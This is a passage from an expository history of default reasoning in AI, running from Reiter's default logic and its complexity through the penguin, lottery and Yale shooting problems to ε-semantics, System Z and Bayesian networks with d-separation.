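The people who worked on these logics did not regard the lack of numbers as a gap. Reiter and Criscuolo distinguished two senses of "most". "Most voters prefer Carter" reports a majority, and someone told that Maureen is a voter would not assume that she prefers Carter. "Most birds fly" also describes a normal bird, so people do assume that a particular bird flies. Their test was to substitute "typically", which sounds right in the sentence about birds but not in the one about voters. They meant default logic only for the second sense, so an expert who says that birds typically fly has left nothing out.

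The example proves less than they wanted, because Carter's majority might be slim, whereas nearly all birds fly. A threshold rule like Kyburg's would separate the two cases without any notion of a normal voter or bird.

Doyle (1988), in *On Universal Theories of Defaults*, gave a better reason to think that a high probability is not what makes a default sensible. He pointed out that it also matters what an assumption saves and what a mistake costs. In the morning he packs his car and starts it without first checking the engine. Let p be the probability that the car works, c the effort of packing and starting it, and C the cost of a full check. Assuming that the car works is the better policy whenever

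p × C > c

If packing and starting take two minutes and a check takes an hour, making the assumption saves time on average as long as p is above 1 in 30. Doyle also found a use for assumptions that are probably false. A visitor to an army base who cannot read the insignia benefits from addressing any soldier as a colonel, because a flattered soldier will be more willing to give directions.

This is a good argument against reading every default as a statement of high probability, but anyone who justifies a rule in Doyle's way still has to estimate a probability and at least two costs. Doyle acknowledged that in most systems the designer guesses whether a default is worthwhile and writes the guess into a rule.

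Default logic also had a precise semantics, which certainty factors had lacked. The definition of an extension determines what a default theory supports, independently of any program. Default logic also helped to explain existing programs. The AI languages Planner and Prolog had a form of "not P" that succeeded whenever an attempt to prove P failed, and Reiter argued that this made them implementations of a default logic. On this view, the arguments that Minsky and others had made against logic in the early 1970s applied only to classical logic.

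The third attraction was the match with how people state what they know. Outside mathematics and the physical sciences, Reiter wrote, most of our knowledge has exceptions, and people seldom list them. They also leave out most negative facts. An airline timetable, for example, could not list every pair of cities the airline does not connect, such as Vancouver and Moscow. The rule that unlisted flights do not exist, which Reiter called the closed world assumption, makes such a list unnecessary. He warned that the rule is safe only if the timetable is complete. If the program's data simply lack information about flights from Vancouver to Chicago, the program will still conclude that there are none.

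### The cost of checking consistency

A default rule is easy to write but can be very hard to apply. It lacks the locality Pearl described in the rules of ordinary logic, because its justification must be consistent with the entire extension.

No algorithm can always decide what follows from a default theory that uses "all" and "some" freely. In classical logic, if a sentence follows from the premises, a systematic search will eventually find a proof. Default logic lacks even this guarantee, as Brewka and colleagues explain. A program has to establish that no proof of the contrary exists before it can apply a default rule, and a search that has found none may just not have run for long enough.

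The problem becomes solvable if the language contains only finitely many yes-or-no statements, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Georg Gottlob and Jonathan Stillman independently determined how hard it is in 1992 (Thomas and Vollmer, *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics*, 2010). Deciding whether a theory has any extension is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and so is deciding whether some extension contains a given formula. Deciding whether every extension contains the formula is complete for the complementary class, in which the "no" answers have the short certificates.

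The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by how hard it is to check a proposed solution. At the first level, a solution may be hard to find but is quick to check, as with a large sudoku. At the second level, checking a solution is itself as hard as a first-level problem. Asking whether a chess player has a move that gives check is like a first-level problem, while asking whether the player has a move to which the opponent has no good reply is like a second-level one. A "complete" problem is as hard as any other at its level.

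In default logic, a proposed solution is a choice of rules to apply. Checking it means showing that the rules' prerequisites follow and that their justifications are consistent with everything the chosen rules imply. These checks can be as hard as any problem at the first level of the polynomial hierarchy. Suppose a theory has 30 rules and 30 yes-or-no statements. There are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, choices of rules, and a plain truth table for checking each choice has the same number of rows. A computer checking a billion rows per second would need about 36 years to go through all the tables. Real programs use much more efficient searches, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

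Thirty yes-or-no variables also gave the billion-entry table that had put AI researchers off probability. An expert can at least write down 30 default rules, so default logic solved the problem of getting the information, but the exponential growth returned when the program had to compute an answer.

Full default logic is hard because a theory can have many candidate extensions and each is hard to check. Restricted versions separate these two difficulties. If the formulas may use "not" but neither "and" nor "or", a theory can still have exponentially many extensions, but each candidate is easy to check, so deciding whether an extension exists drops to the first level of the polynomial hierarchy. If "and" and "or" are allowed but "not" is forbidden, Beyersdorff and colleagues show that every theory has exactly one extension, and that deciding whether a formula belongs to it is as hard as ordinary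 logical inference. But without "not", no belief can contradict a justification, so the rules no longer work as defaults.

ARC's heuristic estimator works only from the arguments that someone gives it, so it avoids the computation needed to establish that no contrary argument exists.

Reiter and Criscuolo suggested that default reasoners could take a similar shortcut, using a network of linked concepts to guide a quick, fallible search for contradictions instead of a full consistency check. Researchers did build efficient systems for limited forms of default reasoning, including logic programming. In the late 1990s, Morgenstern found few applications of nonmonotonic logic outside these systems, and gave the computation needed to check consistency as one reason.

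## Where default rules gave wrong answers, and the repairs, 1981–1996

Even with unlimited computing power, a program that followed Reiter's definition could reach conclusions that the people who wrote its rules would reject. The definition was exact, so researchers could work through small examples by hand, and during the 1980s they found several in which the logic led to conclusions that contradicted common sense.

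### Narrow rules and wide ones

Default logic handled Tweety the penguin correctly as long as "no penguin flies" was a certain fact. If it is only a default rule, "penguins normally do not fly", then the rule about birds and the rule about penguins both apply to Tweety, because all penguins are birds. They conflict in the same way as the rules about Quakers and Republicans, so the theory has two extensions, and Tweety flies in one of them. A sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion about whether Tweety flies. That was a sensible result for Nixon, but a rule about a narrower class should override a rule about a wider one. Reiter's definition does not include this principle, called specificity, and treats all rules alike.

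Reiter and Criscuolo described such conflicts in a report of August 1980 and presented them the next year in *On Interacting Defaults* (1981). In one of their examples, Canadians are typically native English speakers, Quebecois typically are not, and all Quebecois are Canadians. Their repair names the exception in the justification of the wider rule. For birds, it gives

Bird(x) : Flies(x) and not Penguin(x) / Flies(x)

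If the program knows that Tweety is a penguin, the rule about birds no longer applies, and only the rule about penguins does. If it knows only that Tweety is a bird, it still concludes that Tweety flies, without the proof that Tweety is not a penguin that a classical rule with exceptions would need.

The same repair stops some unwanted chains of rules. High school dropouts are typically adults, and adults are typically employed, but these rules don't justify concluding that dropouts are typically employed. No rule here supports the opposite conclusion, so the theory has a single extension, which contains the unwanted one. Reiter and Criscuolo blocked it by naming dropouts as an exception in the rule that adults are typically employed.

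This repair requires whoever writes the rule about birds to know about penguins, and to revise the rule when someone adds ostriches. In classical logic, adding a true sentence to a set of true sentences does no harm. Reiter and Criscuolo pointed out that default theories lack this property, so the designer has to check every new rule against the old ones. They suggested a program that would search for rules that might conflict and ask the designer what to conclude in each case. A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs, though many of these would not need the designer's input.

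Some programs saved computation by storing their knowledge as a network of linked concepts and accepting whichever conclusion had the shorter path. This gives the right answer for Tweety the penguin, who is closer to "does not fly" than to "flies". But path length also depends on how someone phrased the facts. Suppose Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans are typically hawks, and no hawk is a pacifist. These programs would classify John, who is both a Quaker and a Republican, as a pacifist, only because the path to "not a pacifist" goes through "hawk" and is therefore one link longer.

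David Poole, then at the University of Waterloo, wanted the program to work out which rule was more specific. In *On the Comparison of Theories* (1985), he proposed comparing the explanations for two rival answers and preferring the more specific one. He later argued, in *The Effect of Knowledge on Belief* (1990), that this requires distinguishing background knowledge from facts about the case at hand. In the Tweety example, background knowledge includes the fact that every penguin is a bird, but not that every bird is a penguin, so the rule about penguins is narrower. If the program could also use the facts that Tweety is a penguin and a bird, it would find no difference between the two classes.

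Naming exceptions inside rules also fails when the available facts don't settle which exception holds. Poole gave an example in *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us About Default Reasoning* (1989). One rule concludes that a person's left arm is usable if it is consistent to assume that the arm is usable and not broken, and another rule does the same for the right arm. Suppose the program is given the fact that Matt's left or right arm is broken, but not which one. It is consistent with this fact to assume that either arm, taken alone, is not broken, so both rules apply and the program concludes that Matt can use both arms. Reiter's construction tests each justification separately against the extension, so it does not detect that the two cannot both be true.

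### Causes and evidence

Some wrong answers involve no exceptions at all. Take two default rules that seem harmless:

- If the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet.
- If the grass is wet, it rained.

Given only that the sprinkler was on, a program infers from the first rule that the grass is wet, and from the second that it rained. Nothing contradicts rain, so rain is in the theory's only extension, even though a sprinkler is no evidence of rain. The chain from an earthquake to a burglary in a MYCIN-style program had the same fault.

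Pearl, in *Embracing Causality in Default Reasoning* (1987), argued that almost every default rule is one of two kinds. An expectation-evoking rule leads from a cause to its usual effect, as from fire to smoke. An explanation-evoking rule leads from an effect to its usual cause, as from smoke to fire. He proposed labelling every rule in this way, and also labelling every belief by how the program arrived at it. Facts that someone gives the program count as evidence. The labels then determine which rules the program may use next:

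| How the program came to hold the belief | Kind of rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From evidence | Cause to effect | Believes the effect, as an expectation |
| As an expectation | Cause to effect | Believes the effect, as an expectation |
| From evidence | Effect to cause | Believes the cause, from evidence |
| As an expectation | Effect to cause | No conclusion |

Only the last combination is forbidden. If the sprinkler is on, the program can infer an expectation that the grass is wet. It can then use that expectation to predict that your shoes will get wet, but not to conclude that it rained. If you see that the grass is cold and shiny, the belief that the grass is wet comes from evidence, so the program may conclude that it rained.

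A defender of default logic could instead add an exception, "unless the sprinkler was on". Pearl argued against such exceptions with an example about a child, Joe. If Joe can read, he is probably over seven. If Joe's father is a professor of English, Joe can probably read. Chaining the two rules would make the father's job evidence that Joe is over seven. An exception for children of English professors would prevent that, but it would also disable the first rule when a test shows that Joe reads as well as a ten-year-old, and then we should conclude that he is over seven whatever his father does. There would also be too many such exceptions to list.

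Pearl acknowledged that his labels do not handle every case. A car that won't start normally suggests a dead battery, but if we learn that the starter has burned out, we should stop blaming the battery. Learning that Joe's father is a professor, however, should not stop us from inferring Joe's age from the reading test. In both cases we have confirmed an effect and know of a cause for it, but a burned-out starter virtually guarantees that the car won't start, whereas plenty of professors have children who cannot read yet. Labels without degrees of strength cannot capture this difference. Pearl thought a rough scale of strengths might be enough, and advised designers of such logics to check their answers against a Bayesian analysis.

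### Many small risks

Rules that are each nearly always right can be unreliable together. Suppose a program uses 100 default rules, each of which holds in 99 percent of cases, independently of the others. The probability that all 100 conclusions are true is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and 69 rules are enough to bring it below one half. If the conclusions are consistent, default logic puts them all in one extension and does not indicate that at least one is probably false. The 0.37 depends on the independence assumption. If all the exceptions occurred together, the probability would be 0.99, and if no two ever coincided, it would be 0.

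Kyburg had described the extreme case in 1961, and it became known as the lottery paradox. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. The probability that any given ticket loses is 0.999, which seems high enough to accept that it will lose. But accepting this of every ticket contradicts the premise that one of them wins. Kyburg's solution, as with the twenty birds from the aviary, was to accept each sentence without accepting all of them joined by "and". Default logic does not allow this, because an extension contains everything that follows from its members. A theory with the rule "a ticket normally loses" therefore has 1,000 extensions, each with a different winner. A sceptical reasoner cannot conclude that any particular ticket will lose, while a credulous one can conclude that any particular ticket will win.

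Poole found the paradox in ordinary knowledge while using Theorist, his group's program for default reasoning. He imagined a list of all the kinds of bird a program might meet, each unusual in some way. Emus do not fly, hummingbirds are an unusual size, and sandpipers nest on the ground. A program that assumes Tweety is normal in all these respects concludes that Tweety is not an emu, a hummingbird or a sandpiper. If the program has a recorded exception for every kind except canaries, it concludes that Tweety is a canary. If it is then told that canaries are unusually brightly coloured, no kind of bird is left, and it cannot keep all its assumptions. One way to restore consistency is to give up the assumption that Tweety flies, so a sceptical reasoner no longer concludes that Tweety flies, even though the new fact was only about the colour of canaries.

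The presumption of innocence has the same structure. A court presumes that each person is innocent, but when a crime has been committed, somebody is guilty. A sceptical reasoner can then no longer presume that Judge Jones is innocent, only that at least one of Judge Jones and Jack the Ripper is innocent.

Poole proved that no default reasoner can have all four of these properties:

- If "birds fly" is a default and all it knows about Tweety is that Tweety is a bird, it concludes that Tweety flies.
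- If it reaches two conclusions, it also accepts them joined by "and".
- It can represent facts containing "or", together with any default rules that do not directly conflict.
- It does not conclude anything it knows to be false.

In the proof, a reasoner starts with the facts that Tweety is a bird and that every bird is of one of n kinds, along with n default rules, one for each kind, that birds are normally not of that kind. By the first property, it concludes for each kind that Tweety is not of that kind, and by the second, it accepts all these conclusions together. This contradicts the fact that Tweety is of one of the kinds, which violates the fourth property. Sceptical reasoners and circumscription give up the first property, credulous reasoners and many systems based on probability give up the second, and networks of linked concepts give up the third.

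One reply Poole considered was to treat defaults as conventions of communication. If you tell me that Tweety is a bird and do not mention flying, the convention lets me assume you mean that Tweety flies. On this view, if there are several extensions, somebody left out something they should have said, and the program can ask for it. The view is consistent, but it is of little use to a program that learns about birds by watching them.

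In *Justification and Defeat* (1994), the philosopher John Pollock admitted that default logic, circumscription and his own theory all tended to mishandle cases of this kind, and proposed a logical solution. In *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (1997), Doerpmund argued that Pollock's theory still failed on the lottery paradox, for the reason Poole had given.

### The Yale shooting problem

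An example from Yale did the most to shake confidence in these logics. People expected default rules to express the fact that most things stay as they are when something happens, and Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested whether they could. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person who was alive at the start. A default rule says that facts normally persist, and a certain fact says that firing a loaded gun kills the person. In the intended extension, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the person dies. In a second extension, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives. Each extension contains one exception to persistence, so a sceptical reasoner cannot say whether the person is dead. The same thing happened in Reiter's logic, circumscription and the logic McDermott had founded with Doyle,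 although there was only one default rule and it looked right. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the extension in which exceptions come as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott objected that this preference was then the real theory of the reasoning, and the logic merely a notation for it. In notes from January 1986, which include a message headed *temporal reasoning and default logic*, McCarthy conceded that circumscription in its present form did not always do what was wanted. McDermott went on to write a critique of the view that logic is the proper theory of thinking, and Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with him.

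### Defaults as very high probabilities

Pearl and several others went back to probability for a repair, but without asking anyone for exact numbers. They read the rule "a normally b" as

P(b | a) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is a very small positive number. A conclusion follows from a set of rules if we can bring its probability as close to 1 as we like by making ε small enough, whatever the other probabilities are. The philosopher Ernest Adams had worked out a logic of this kind, which became known as ε-semantics. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, give the fullest account of what it could and could not do.

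Specificity now takes care of itself. Suppose the rules say that birds fly, penguins are birds and penguins do not fly. Then

P(flies | penguin and bird) ≤ P(flies | penguin) / P(bird | penguin) ≤ ε / (1 − ε)

With an ε of 0.01, a penguin that is a bird has at most about a 1 percent chance of being able to fly. The rule about birds doesn't need to mention penguins. The rules also imply that penguins are rare among birds, since otherwise too many birds would be unable to fly.

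That implication conflicts with Poole's list of birds. If each kind of bird is an exception to some rule about birds, each can make up only about 1 percent of birds when ε is 0.01. Ten such kinds could make up only about 10 percent, but together they are supposed to include every bird. The rules are therefore inconsistent under ε-semantics, which at least exposes the problem at the start. Poole took this as a reason not to use the method for birds at all, because the share of birds that cannot fly is not vanishingly small.

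Eric Neufeld and J. D. Horton showed how far real probabilities can depart from this ideal. Under ε-semantics, if students in class 1 and students in class 2 are normally science students, then a student who is in one class or the other is normally a science student. In *Conditioning on disjunctive knowledge*, Neufeld and Horton imagine two classes that share three science students, while each has two arts students of its own. Science students make up 60 percent of each class but only 3 of the 7 students enrolled. Requiring a higher percentage in each class does not help if there are enough classes. If 99 science students attend all of 891 classes, and each class also has one arts student who attends no other, then every class is 99 percent science students, but 90 percent of the people enrolled study arts. The inference is valid in ε-semantics only because ε can shrink while the number of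 classes stays fixed.

A more immediate problem was that ε-semantics is too cautious. It does not let us conclude that red birds fly from the rule that birds fly, because that rule would still hold if red birds were a very rare group that cannot fly. Default logic does draw the conclusion, because nothing contradicts it. ε-semantics satisfies specificity but not irrelevance, the principle that a fact with no bearing on a conclusion should not affect it.

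### Ranking the rules about penguins

Pearl's System Z (1990) adds the assumption that everything is as normal as the rules permit. It gives each possible state of the world a rank, a whole number that measures how surprising that state would be. A rank of k corresponds to a probability on the order of ε^k. If ε is 0.01, rank 1 means about one in a hundred and rank 2 about one in ten thousand. In System Z, b follows by default from a if b is true in all the lowest-ranked states where a is true.

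To find the ranks, System Z first sorts the rules. Goldszmidt and Pearl's example includes these four:

1. Birds fly.
2. Penguins are birds.
3. Penguins do not fly.
4. Birds have wings.

For each rule, the program looks for a possible case that fits the rule and breaks none of the others. A flying bird with wings that is not a penguin fits both "birds fly" and "birds have wings" and breaks no other rule, so these two rules get priority 0. No such case exists for the rules about penguins, because a penguin would have to be a bird and therefore both fly and not fly. The program sets aside the two rules with priority 0 and tries again. A penguin that is a bird and does not fly breaks none of the remaining rules, so the two rules about penguins get priority 1.

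A state that breaks no rule has rank 0. Any other state has a rank one higher than the highest priority among the rules it breaks:

| Kind of animal | Rules it breaks | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Flying bird with wings, not a penguin | None | 0 |
| Flightless bird with wings, not a penguin | Birds fly | 1 |
| Flightless penguin with wings | Birds fly | 1 |
| Flightless penguin without wings | Birds fly; birds have wings | 1 |
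| Flying penguin with wings | Penguins do not fly | 2 |

All the penguins in the table are birds. The most normal penguins have rank 1 and do not fly, so the program concludes that penguins do not fly. No rule mentions colour, so a red bird that flies has rank 0 and one that does not has rank 1, and the program concludes that red birds fly. System Z also chains rules. If we add the rule that flying animals are airborne, it concludes that birds are airborne, which does not follow from ε-semantics alone.

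Sorting n rules takes at most about n² tests of ordinary logical consistency, and answering each question afterwards takes about log n more tests. These tests are fast for many simple kinds of rule, whereas in full default logic even checking one candidate extension can be hard.

But System Z cannot conclude either that penguins have wings or that they lack them. The table gives rank 1 to flightless penguins both with and without wings, because the rank depends only on the most important broken rule. Once a penguin breaks "birds fly", also breaking "birds have wings" does not raise its rank. System Z therefore treats penguins as abnormal birds in every respect, and they inherit none of the default properties of birds.

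Goldszmidt and Pearl's extension of System Z lets whoever writes the rules give each one a strength. If "birds have wings" is stronger than "birds fly", the program concludes that penguins have wings. Goldszmidt and Pearl did not consider this entirely satisfactory. If the rules also include a class of wingless birds, the program should conclude both that penguins have wings and that wingless birds fly, but no choice of strengths produces both conclusions.

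Another approach, maximum entropy, adds up the penalties for all the broken rules. If breaking "birds fly" and breaking "birds have wings" each carry a penalty of 1, a flightless penguin with wings has rank 1 and one without wings has rank 2, so by default penguins have wings. Adding the penalties reflects a convention that properties are independent unless the rules connect them. ARC's heuristic arguments start from a similar presumption about mathematical quantities. Maximum entropy gives better answers than System Z on such questions, but finding the penalties is computationally hard even for rules of a very simple form.

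System Z does not solve the problem of many small risks either. The rank of "at least one of these 100 rules fails" is the lowest rank among the individual failures, so if each failure has rank 1, it has rank 1 too. The program still accepts all 100 conclusions. Goldszmidt and Pearl considered this a reasonable tradeoff for being able to join beliefs with "and", since everyday reasoning mostly uses short chains.

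### Adding causes to the ranking

The rankings still did not distinguish causes from evidence. Goldszmidt and Pearl illustrated this with two rules about a car. If you turn the key, the car starts. If you turn the key and the battery is dead, it does not start. System Z concludes that the battery is fine whenever someone turns the key, because a dead battery would then break one of the rules. When nobody turns the key, neither rule applies, and System Z concludes nothing about the battery. Turning the key thus appears to be evidence about the battery, which nobody who wrote the rules intended.

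Their remedy was to require every rule to run from cause to effect and to draw the rules as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. They then assumed that once we know an event's direct causes, other events that it does not itself influence tell us nothing more about it. In the car example, the key and the battery have no causes in the graph, so they must be independent. For ranks, this means that

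rank(key turned and battery dead) = rank(key turned) + rank(battery dead)

just as the probabilities of independent events multiply. System Z's ranking breaks this equation, since it gives the two events a rank of 0 separately and 1 together. Under the new assumption, the only way to satisfy both rules is to make a dead battery surprising whether or not anyone turns the key.

The same assumption resolves a version of the Yale shooting problem. This version adds the rule that leaving the headlights on for 12 hours drains the battery. When someone does this and then turns the key, System Z finds two equally normal outcomes. In one, the battery is dead and the car doesn't start, which breaks the rule that turning the key starts it. In the other, the battery still works and the car starts, which breaks the headlight rule. The working battery corresponds to the gun that became unloaded during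 the wait. In the causal version, the program measures how surprising each event is given its direct causes. A dead battery is unsurprising after 12 hours of headlights, and a car that won't start is unsurprising when its battery is dead. A working battery would be surprising, so the program concludes that the car will not start.

The causal ranking also avoids a bad side effect of Shoham's preference for late exceptions. Suppose a gun is loaded at the beginning of the day and someone finds it unloaded at the end. Shoham's preference implies that the gun stayed loaded until the last moment. The causal ranking supports only the conclusion that it became unloaded at some point during the day.

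The sprinkler chain cannot arise, because rules from effect to cause, such as one from wet grass to rain, are not allowed. The program can still reason from effects to causes by comparing the ranks of the possible states. However, the rules do not always determine a single best ranking. If a causes c and b prevents c, for example, two rankings are equally good, and they differ on what happens when a and b occur together. Goldszmidt and Pearl still regarded the general method for completing such rankings as a research problem.

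In their system, the rank of a complete state of the world is the sum of the ranks of its individual events, each given its direct causes. If we replace the ranks with probabilities and the sum with a product, we get the formula that defines a Bayesian network.

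## Bayesian networks: independence written into a graph, 1982–1993

The graph that Goldszmidt and Pearl used for their rankings came from work that Pearl had begun at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the early 1980s. In *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982), he complained that many AI researchers had accepted the "myth" that any respectable program for reasoning under uncertainty has to bend or drop some of the rules of probability. He kept the rules and looked for a better way to store and use the probability distribution.

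*On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 1988) traces the idea of drawing causes as a graph to the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1921. Economists, statisticians and decision analysts had their own versions. Pearl wanted a program to use the graph for reasoning as well as for storing knowledge.

### From the chain rule to a graph

A Bayesian network consists of a directed acyclic graph and a table for each node. The nodes are variables, and arrows run between some of them. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. If an arrow runs from one node to another, the first is a parent of the second. A node's table gives the probability of each of its values given each combination of its parents' values.

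Mr. Holmes's burglar alarm, which a program in the style of MYCIN got wrong, makes a small example. With a single neighbour, and with arrows drawn from cause to effect, the graph is

burglary → alarm ← earthquake → newscast

alarm → call

Using initials for the five variables, we can write their joint distribution as

P(B, E, A, N, C) = P(B) × P(E | B) × P(A | B, E) × P(N | B, E, A) × P(C | B, E, A, N)

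This is the chain rule, which holds for every distribution. By the definition of conditional probability, P(B) × P(E | B) is the probability of B and E together. Multiplying by P(A | B, E) gives the probability of B, E and A together, and so on. The five factors still need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 numbers, as many as the full table.

The saving comes from what we know about alarms and earthquakes. Burglaries have no bearing on earthquakes, so P(E | B) is just P(E). Once we know whether there was an earthquake, the burglary and the alarm tell us nothing more about the newscast, so the fourth factor shrinks to P(N | E). The neighbour reacts only to the alarm, so the last one shrinks to P(C | A). This leaves

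P(B) × P(E) × P(A | B, E) × P(N | E) × P(C | A)

which needs 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10 numbers. Each factor is now the probability of one variable given its parents in the graph. The general formula is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Pearl, in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (1986), turned this derivation into a procedure for building the graph. The modeler puts the variables in some order. For each variable, an expert names the smallest set of earlier variables that, once known, makes the other earlier ones irrelevant to it. The modeler then draws an arrow to the variable from each member of that set.

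The reduction is much greater for larger problems. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents needs 2³ = 8 numbers, so thirty variables with at most three parents each need at most 240, while the full table needs about 1.07 billion. The expert who produces one number per second would finish the network within four minutes, but the full table would take 34 years.

Any order of the variables yields a correct network, but a bad order can make the network useless. Pearl's example was a set of coins and a detector that goes off if any of them lands heads. With ten coins, putting the coins first gives ten arrows, one from each coin to the detector. If the detector comes first, each coin depends on the detector and on all the earlier coins, because once the detector has gone off, a row of tails makes heads more likely among the remaining coins. That graph has 55 arrows, one between every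 pair of nodes. Pearl thought people rarely have this problem because they naturally put causes before effects.

The recipe also prevents contradictions. Suppose someone says that each pair among three friends disagrees on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions. This is impossible, because at least two of the three must give the same answer to any such question, so the average rate of disagreement between pairs cannot exceed two thirds. Pearl warned that probabilities for overlapping pairs will normally contradict each other in this way, while leaving out a pair makes some questions unanswerable. In a Bayesian network, the expert can fill in each table without looking at the others, and the product of the tables always defines exactly one joint distribution, whereas a default theory can have several extensions or none.

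### A missing arrow is a claim

An arrow from A to B allows B to depend directly on A but does not require it, since the probabilities in B's table may be the same for every value of A. Leaving the arrow out rules out that direct dependence. All of a network's assumptions therefore come from its missing arrows, and a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables can represent any distribution.

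These assumptions can be checked. The diagnostic programs of the 1960s and 1970s correspond to a graph with an arrow from the disease to each symptom and no arrows between symptoms. For the clinic with fever and chills, the missing arrow implies that the two symptoms are independent among patients with the disease. Since 80 percent of those patients have a fever and 80 percent have chills, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent should have both. The clinic's records would show that this is false, because the same patients have both symptoms and the actual figure is 80 percent. A better graph is disease → fever → chills, which gives the correct 47 percent probability of disease for a patient with both symptoms, instead of the 88 percent from the first graph.

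Experts can also find such errors by thinking about the graph. In *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (1987), Henrion describes building a network of about 30 nodes with a plant pathologist who advised apple growers on root damage. The expert first drew arrows from records of winter cold to two effects, cold stress in the orchard and reports of cold stress in the region. This graph implied that once you know the weather records, the regional reports give no further information about cold stress in the orchard. On reflection the expert disagreed. The discussion revealed that he had been using another variable without naming it, whether there had actually been cold stress in the region. Adding it as a node between the records and the two effects made the independence claim acceptable.

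Henrion, following Pearl, concluded that a failed independence assumption often points to a missing variable. MYCIN's assumption was hidden, so its doctors had no chance to disagree with it. The assumptions behind one of ARC's heuristic arguments are also harder to check than those in a graph, because they cover every connection that nobody has yet argued for.

Some true independences cannot appear in the graph. For example, if a bell rings whenever two tossed fair coins match, the bell is independent of either coin alone, since it rings half the time whether that coin lands heads or tails. But it depends on the two coins together, so the graph needs an arrow from each coin to the bell. Geiger and Pearl accepted this limitation because storing every independence in an arbitrary distribution can take an exponential amount of space. They required only that every independence the graph shows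 hold in the distribution.

### Reading independence from the graph

A network's author states only a few independences directly, one for each variable, but these imply many more. Pearl's test for finding them is d-separation, where the d stands for "directional". It rests on the three ways in which two arrows can meet at a variable:

| Connection | Example | If the middle variable is unknown | If it is known |
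|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | burglary → alarm → call | The outer two are dependent | They are independent |
| Fork | newscast ← earthquake → alarm | The outer two are dependent | They are independent |
| Collider | burglary → alarm ← earthquake | The outer two are independent | They are dependent |

The chain and the fork are easy to accept. In the chain, a burglary makes a call more likely only by setting off the alarm, so if Holmes knows the alarm is ringing, the call gives him no further evidence of a burglary. In the fork, a newscast about an earthquake makes a ringing alarm more likely only because the newscast is evidence of the earthquake.

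The collider behaves the opposite way, because observing a common effect makes its causes dependent. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent until Holmes learns that the alarm has gone off. Evidence for either one then makes the other less likely, since either could explain the alarm. Observing an effect of the alarm is enough to create this dependence, as when Holmes gets his neighbour's call but does not hear the alarm himself.

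The full test looks at every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows along the way. The known variables block a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The path has a chain or fork whose middle variable is known.
- The path has a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is known.

If the known variables block every path, they d-separate the two variables, which are then independent given what is known.

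In Holmes's network, the only path from the newscast to the burglary runs through the earthquake and the alarm. The alarm is a collider on this path, so on an ordinary day the newscast doesn't change the probability of a burglary. After the neighbour's call, the path is open and the newscast makes a burglary less likely. If Holmes has also felt the ground shake and is certain of the earthquake, the fork at the earthquake blocks the path again, and the newscast has no further effect. A fixed rule from "earthquake" to "no burglary" could not produce all three results.

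Verma and Pearl, in *Causal Networks* (1988), proved that every independence found by d-separation follows from those the network's author stated. Geiger and Pearl proved the converse. If d-separation does not find an independence, some distribution that fits the graph violates it, so no other test that uses only the graph can find more. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for a definition of separation that considers every function by which the nodes might determine one another's values.

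The test is also fast. Geiger, Verma and Pearl, in *d-Separation* (1989), gave an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the number of arrows. They used it to find which tables matter for a given question. They treated the numbers in each table as an extra parent of its node, then checked whether that parent was d-separated from the answer. For example, if Holmes wants to know how often his neighbour is likely to call, nobody needs to estimate the numbers in the table for newscasts.

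D-separation also handles the red-bird example, which ε-semantics could not. If no open path connects colour with flight once we know that an animal is a bird, then red birds are as likely to fly as birds in general. Someone still has to judge that colour is irrelevant, and they record that judgement by leaving out the arrow.

### Rain, a sprinkler and wet grass

The sprinkler that misled default logic shows how the graph and the numbers work together. Suppose rain has a probability of 0.2 on any day and the sprinkler runs with a probability of 0.3, independently of the rain. Either can wet the grass, so the graph is

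rain → wet grass ← sprinkler

The grass is wet with probability 0.99 if there was rain and the sprinkler ran, 0.9 if only one of these happened, and 0 if neither did. The formula for the network then gives the probability of each way the grass could get wet:

| Rain | Sprinkler | Calculation | Probability with wet grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.99 | 0.0594 |
| Yes | No | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.126 |
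| No | Yes | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.216 |
| No | No | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0 | 0 |

The total probability of wet grass is 0.4014. The rows with rain make up 0.0594 + 0.126 = 0.1854 of this, so seeing wet grass raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.1854 / 0.4014, or 0.46. If you then learn that the sprinkler ran, only the first and third rows remain possible, and the probability of rain falls to 0.0594 / (0.0594 + 0.216), or 0.22.

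In this pattern, called explaining away, confirming one cause of an effect makes another cause less probable. The probability of rain ends up slightly above 0.2 because the grass is a little more likely to be wet with both causes than with the sprinkler alone. If you know only that the sprinkler ran, the probability of rain stays at exactly 0.2, whereas the default rules in the previous section concluded that it had rained.

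The arrows in the graph show that learning about the sprinkler does not change the probability of rain before anyone looks at the grass, but may change it afterwards. They do not determine whether the probability would then rise or fall.

Suppose the lawn drains so well that it usually takes both rain and the sprinkler to soak it. The grass is wet with probability 0.9 if both occurred and 0.1 otherwise. The graph is the same, and wet grass again raises the probability of rain to 0.46. Learning that the sprinkler ran now raises it further, to 0.69, because the sprinkler makes wet grass more likely only if it also rained.

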